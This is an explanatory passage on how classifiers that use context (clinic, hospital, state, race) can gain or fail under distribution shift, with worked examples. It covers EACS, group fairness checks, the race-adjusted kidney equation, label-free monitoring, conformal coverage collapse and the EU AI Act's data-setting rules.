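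1. Train a separate predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled data.
2. In each training context, measure every predictor's error and summarise the inputs, for example by their averages, spreads and correlations.
3. Train a selector to choose a predictor with a low error from the summary alone.
4. In a new context, summarise the unlabelled inputs and use the predictor that the selector chooses.

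Their main example has an outcome Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise. Nobody records C₁, but the feature X = C₁ − C₂ + noise can stand in for it. If every cause and noise term has a variance of 1, the best prediction is 1.5 × C₂ + 0.5 × X. Its squared error is 1.5, compared with 2 for a prediction from C₂ alone. If the noise in X then grows to a variance above 3, perhaps because a laboratory changes its equipment, this prediction becomes worse than the one from C₂ alone. Detecting the change requires no labels, because the variance of X rises from 3 to more than 5 while that of C₂ stays the same.

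In simulations of this example, EACS had lower error than always using X or always dropping it. When the outcome was noisy and training contexts were few or had few cases each, EACS sometimes did worse than always using X. It also cannot learn when to drop X if the link held in every training context.

Some changes cannot be told apart without labels. If C₁ itself becomes more variable, the variance of X rises in exactly the same way, but X becomes more useful. The inputs look identical in the two situations but the right choices are opposite, so no method that uses only unlabelled inputs can be right in both.

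Zuo and Wang also compared EACS with a context-aware linear model, which receives the same kind of summary and can adjust every weight. All their tasks predict a number rather than a class, and the table gives squared errors:

| Task | EACS | Context-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, each day a context | 33.78 | 30.37 |
| Income, each state a context, learned summary | 0.6140 | 0.6134 |
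| Income, simple fixed summary | 0.6152 | 1.1792 |
| Simulation, standard settings | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| Simulation with eight irrelevant features added | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Simulation with training shifts up to half the largest test shift | 2.11 | 2.36 |

On bicycle rentals, a pooled model with all four weather features had an error of 35.08. EACS improved on this, but adjusting the weights did so by much more. A method that accepts only invariant features found none, so it predicted the overall average and had an error of 47.44. On income, the pooled model scored 0.6165, and its differences from both adaptive methods were small compared with the variation between groups of states.

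The context-aware model did badly with the fixed summary mainly because of Alaska, where its error was 24.11 and EACS's was 0.89. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states, so the model extrapolated its weights. EACS can only choose or average existing predictors, which limits its error.

### When to use, remove or ignore the context

Using the context makes sense when the best prediction for the same input differs between contexts and the training contexts cover the range expected in use. Adjusting all the weights suits a model with few features and many training contexts. With many features, or with new contexts near the edge of the training range, adjusting only which features the model uses is safer.

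Removing a feature makes sense when its relation to the class could reverse or lose more than half its strength, and the remaining features are good enough on their own. A developer who has many training contexts, some of which break the relation, can use a method such as IRM to detect this and tune it on held-out contexts. If the relation held in every training context, none of these methods can detect the danger, and the developer has to decide from knowledge of the subject. For example, a hospital's name printed in the corner of an X-ray is worth covering up even if it predicted the diagnosis perfectly in all the training hospitals.

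In other cases, a well-tuned pooled model with all the features is hard to beat. It works well when one rule holds in every context, as it does for most pictures of everyday objects. It is also the sensible default when there are only three or four training contexts and no reason to distrust a feature, because so few contexts provide too little evidence to learn either how to use the context or what to remove.

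## How correction by context fails, and what to check in use

A model that uses context depends on more assumptions than a pooled model. If the recorded context is wrong, or its effect has changed since training, correcting for it can be worse than not correcting at all.

### Missing and wrong values

If a receptionist records exercise wrongly, the classifier applies the wrong threshold and is right only 51% of the time, whether the record misses exercise or reports it falsely. With 10% of the records wrong, overall accuracy falls from 97.7% to 93.1%. The pooled model, which is right 75% of the time, is more accurate only when almost half of the records are wrong.

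The smaller the gain from a correction, the fewer wrong context values it takes to cancel that gain. Suppose a correction raises accuracy by g points over the pooled model when the context value is right, and lowers it by l points when the value is wrong. It breaks even when the share of wrong values is g / (g + l). With a gain of 2 points and a loss of 10, it breaks even when one record in six has the wrong value.

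A systematic fault does more damage than random errors. Some software stores an empty field as 0, which here means "rested". At a clinic beside a running track, every runner with an empty field would get the threshold for rested people, and every record would look valid. A sudden rise in the share of one value is a sign of this fault. Developers can guard against it by storing "unknown" as a separate value, and by asking a few patients again and comparing their answers with the records.

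When the context value is unknown, the classifier can still decide the cases where the value would not change the prediction. A reading below 37.2 °C points to health with or without exercise, and one above 38.4 °C points to illness. With the mix of patients used earlier, this rule decides 51% of cases and is right in 97.8% of those. For the other 49%, someone has to ask about exercise. With more contexts, a developer can run the model once with each plausible value and withhold the prediction if the results differ.

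### Values outside the training range

Suppose the clinic had recorded minutes of exercise and found a rise of 0.02 degrees per minute in people who exercised for up to an hour. A linear correction would then subtract 4.8 degrees after a four-hour marathon, so a runner with a dangerous temperature of 40.5 °C would get a corrected reading of 35.7 °C and be labelled "healthy". The huge error for Alaska in the income data arose in a similar way.

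This failure is easy to check for because it shows in the context variable itself. The developer stores the range of each context variable in the training data and compares every new value with it. Limiting the correction to the largest one that the data support, here 1.2 degrees, would leave the runner's corrected temperature at 39.3 degrees, and the runner would be correctly labelled sick. Combinations of values need checking too, because a patient may have an ordinary age and an ordinary weight that never occurred together in training.

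Identifiers are an extreme case. In two of the supply-chain tasks on which Lee saw the worst failures, the most important feature was the sales document number, and only 2% of its values occurred in both the training and test periods.

### A context that went with the class in training

A classifier might be trained on 100 patients from two hospitals, 50 of them sick. A blood test is positive in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people at both hospitals. Hospital A supplied 45 of the 50 sick patients, but only because the researchers recruited them from its specialist ward. When the classifier is used, each hospital sends its ordinary patients, half of whom are sick.

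| Hospital and test | Training: sick | Training: healthy | Prediction | In use: sick | In use: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 36 | 1 | Sick | 20 | 5 |
| A, negative | 9 | 4 | Sick | 5 | 20 |
| B, positive | 4 | 9 | Healthy | 20 | 5 |
| B, negative | 1 | 36 | Healthy | 5 | 20 |

A model that uses only the blood test is right for 80 of the 100 training patients. Adding the hospital as an input raises that to 90, because the best rule is now to ignore the test and label everyone at hospital A sick and everyone at hospital B healthy. In use, that rule is right for 50 patients out of 100, while the blood test alone would still be right for 80. A random split of the training data would not reveal the problem.

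Counting the classes in each context, as recommended before normalising, reveals the imbalance but not whether it is an accident. If the model were meant for the specialist ward, where nine in ten patients really are sick, the 90% would be genuine. To tell which, the developer has to find out how the cases were collected.

Another check is to change only the hospital code. Here that flips every prediction, which no plausible difference between two laboratories would justify.

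If the imbalance is an accident, prior correction can remove it. The odds of being sick at A were 45 to 5 in training and are 1 to 1 in use, so we divide the model's odds there by nine. For a patient at A with a negative test, the odds fall from 2.25 to 0.25, and the prediction changes to healthy. The opposite correction at B brings accuracy back to 80%. However, prior correction relies on A's healthy patients resembling healthy patients elsewhere, and the training data include only five of them to judge by.

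### Gains on average and losses in a group

A correction can also raise average accuracy and lower it for some of the people whose details it uses. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained a logistic regression to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, with and without sex and age group as inputs. The two attributes reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but not for everyone:

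| Group | People | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

The losses are about one extra mistake among the young men and three among the older women, so the table alone is weak evidence. The researchers report that the effects also appear in test data.

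One cause is a missing interaction term, such as one between sex and age. In an invented example, all 25 young men and all 25 older women are sick, while all 24 young women and all 27 older men are healthy. A model that uses neither sex nor age labels everyone healthy and makes 50 mistakes. The best linear model with separate terms for sex and age makes only 24 mistakes, but it mislabels all the young women, whom the simpler model got right.

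Suriyakumar and colleagues propose that every group should gain, or at least not lose, from disclosing its attribute. A model passes their "fair use" test if two conditions hold for each group:

- Its predictions are at least as accurate as those of a generic model trained without the attributes.
- Its predictions are at least as accurate when members report their true group as when they report any other.

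The test requires training only one more model. Six groups give 36 comparisons, so a few may fail by chance. The developer needs to use held-out data and allow for the number of comparisons.

Judged by error rate, the usual logistic regression failed significantly for at least one group on four of six clinical datasets. No remedy worked in every case. For apnoea, using a separate model for each group cut the overall test error by 7.0 points compared with the generic model, but raised one group's error by 7.8 points. On another dataset, separate models raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by about 10 points.

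They also predicted deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, using sex and race as attributes. Average error fell by 1.4 points. It fell by 8.1 points for white men but rose by 2.7 for Black men and 1.9 for men in the "other" category. The paper's text gives a slightly different range of gains from its table. The simplest repair is to use the generic model for any group whose error rises. Those groups should be identified using data separate from the final test data, because a fifth of 2,066 patients divided among six groups leaves some very small samples.

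Few developers check. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review of 84 studies of software for surgical decisions, only five of which reported any equity analysis.

### The kidney equation

The longest dispute in medicine over a group attribute is about race in estimates of kidney function. Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The equations therefore raised Black patients' estimates by about 16%.

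In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. The adjustment would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, so the patient would have to wait for the disease to progress to start accumulating time. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* argues that the adjustment delayed diagnoses and transplants, and that such adjustments generally lack a sound scientific basis. Race is also a social category, which one yes-or-no input represents crudely.

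A task force of two American kidney organisations recommended removing race from the eGFR calculation in 2021. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, the national transplant network (OPTN) made a refitted equation without race compulsory for transplant candidates from 27 July 2022. OPTN also let Black candidates already on the list claim the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral equation. The American Kidney Fund reports that more than 21,000 people gained waiting time, with an average gain of more than a year and a half. It also describes a study that associated the change with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients.

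The new equation also has errors. In validation data from 4,050 people, the old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimates it by 3.9 in others, so the gap between the groups has grown. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured function. Williams also cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their kidney disease diagnosis under the new equation.

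A low estimate of kidney function helps a patient who needs a transplant but can harm one who needs chemotherapy, because doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when the kidneys are weak. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues with 340 Black patients and ten drugs. Without the race term, the number of patients who were ineligible or needed a lower dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because it deleted the race term from the old equation instead of using the refitted one. In the validation data, deletion alone underestimated Black participants' kidney function by 7.1 units, about twice as much as the refitted equation did.

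A better measurement could resolve part of the dispute. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Combining cystatin C with creatinine, without using race, gives estimates that are more accurate than those from creatinine alone and differ less between the groups.

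### Race and unequal data quality

Removing race can also lower the priority of Black patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, predicted bowel cancer over ten years in 77,836 adults, 69% Black and the rest White. One input was whether a close relative had had the disease. Black participants reported this less often (5.9% against 8.4%) and answered "don't know" more often, although they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer.

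The answer was also less informative for Black participants. In a model that included race and its interaction with family history, a positive answer multiplied the odds of cancer by only 1.02 for Black participants, compared with 1.80 for White participants. A model without race applies one figure to everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and adding race improved calibration for both. Adding race raised the overall AUC only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613, but it changed decisions. The share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

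Zink and colleagues think unequal reporting is an important cause, but not the only one. Missed family histories can explain little of the difference. Even if every Black participant who answered "don't know" had an affected relative, the ratio of 1.80 would fall only to about 1.7. Mistaken positive answers, or something else, must account for the rest. Missed histories also can't explain most of the model's other finding, that Black participants without a reported family history had 1.38 times the odds of White ones. The researchers attribute this to several causes, including unequal access to screening and care.

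Race stands in for several unrecorded causes here, much as it did for whatever causes higher creatinine. Dropping race removes the adjustment but leaves those causes in place. Zink and colleagues warn that adjustment can fail in other settings, for example when the training labels are biased. In both disputes, the practical test is to compare each group's errors and resulting decisions with and without race, and to look for a measurement that would make race unnecessary.

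### Monitoring without labels

Once a classifier is in use, correct answers may take months to arrive. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, points out that developers often cannot calculate accuracy at this stage. They can still monitor the context variables, the inputs, the predictions and the feature attributions.

Watching these figures separately in each context is important because the overall figure can hide a change. In the two-hospital example, half of all blood tests are positive both in training and in use, but at hospital A the share falls from 74% in training to 50% in use, while the model still labels every patient there as sick.

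A feature attribution measures how far one feature moved one prediction up or down. In a linear model, it is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Mougan Navarro compares the attributions on new data with those on the training data and calls any difference "explanation shift". If a basketball team visits the clinic, the distribution of shoe sizes changes, but a model that gives shoe size no weight has the same attributions as before, so there is no false alarm. In Mougan Navarro's experiments on synthetic and real data, comparing attributions was a more sensitive indicator of changes in the model's behaviour than comparing the data directly.

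None of these signals can detect a change in only the right answers, such as the halved price of bicycle hire described earlier, so each new context also needs a small labelled sample. The sample should be random, because a clinic that follows up only the patients its model flagged won't find the sick people the model missed. With 50 cases and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a slight decline.

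If the aim is only to find out whether the correction still helps, it takes fewer labels to run the pooled model alongside the corrected one and label the cases where they disagree. With two classes, exactly one model is right in each of those cases. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 patients and the corrected model is right on 15 of the 20. Its accuracy on the 100 patients is then 10 percentage points higher, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two models were equally accurate. Labelling the other 80 patients would add nothing to the comparison, though it would be needed to estimate either model's accuracy.

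### When a promised coverage fails

The sets of candidate classes in Lee's supply-chain study came from conformal prediction. In this technique, the developer uses labelled cases held back from training to decide how many classes a set needs to contain the right one as often as promised. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as those held back.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of prediction sets containing the right class fell to 22%, 14% and 12% on three of the eight tasks, instead of the promised 90%. On the failing tasks, the sets became smaller as they became less reliable, so withholding predictions with large sets would not have caught the problem.

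Lee found a warning sign that developers can calculate before deployment. Tasks tended to lose more coverage when the most important feature had a larger share of all feature attribution, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across 16 tasks. In the three tasks that collapsed, this share was between 47% and 54%. But it was also above Lee's 40% threshold in two other supply-chain tasks, one of which lost almost no coverage. Lee derived the threshold from these same eight supply-chain tasks. The warning sign also worked much less well for neural networks than for the boosted decision trees in the main study.

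Repairs had mixed results. A method that keeps adjusting the sets raised coverage by 48 to 72 points on the three tasks, but on one of them a typical set then contained at least 74% of the 459 classes, too many to be of much use. Retraining every quarter gained 19 points on one task and only 2 on another.

### Deciding beforehand when to stop

It is best to fix the response to each warning before the classifier goes into use, when nobody yet has a result to defend. For the thermometer clinic, the rules might be:

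| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Exercise unknown | Decide only if both thresholds give the same answer; otherwise ask |
| More exercise than anyone did in training | No prediction |
| Share of "unknown" or of "exercised" doubles in a week | Check the records against 20 patients' own answers |
| Patients from a new clinic | Label 50 random cases before relying on the correction |
| Corrected model right in fewer than half of 20 disagreements | Return to the pooled model |

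The numbers are invented, and the right ones depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Returning to the pooled model isn't always safe, because it may be just as wrong in a context unlike any in its training data. In that case, the only sensible response is to withhold predictions until there are labels. A model that adapts itself in use also needs a saved copy of its original weights, in case the adaptation collapses.

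### What EU law asks about the setting of use

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 10*, the text in force since July 2026, the data for training, validation and testing must take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use, as far as the intended purpose requires. Software for a children's hospital would be hard to defend under this rule if all of its data came from adults. The paragraph does not require a particular method, such as a held-out context test, or a minimum accuracy in each setting.

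Under Recital 122, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider should be presumed to comply with the relevant data-governance measure if it trained and tested its system on data reflecting the system's intended setting.

The duty does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. That annex covers medical devices, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, so the later date applies to most diagnostic software. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026) gives the delay in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. By then the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.
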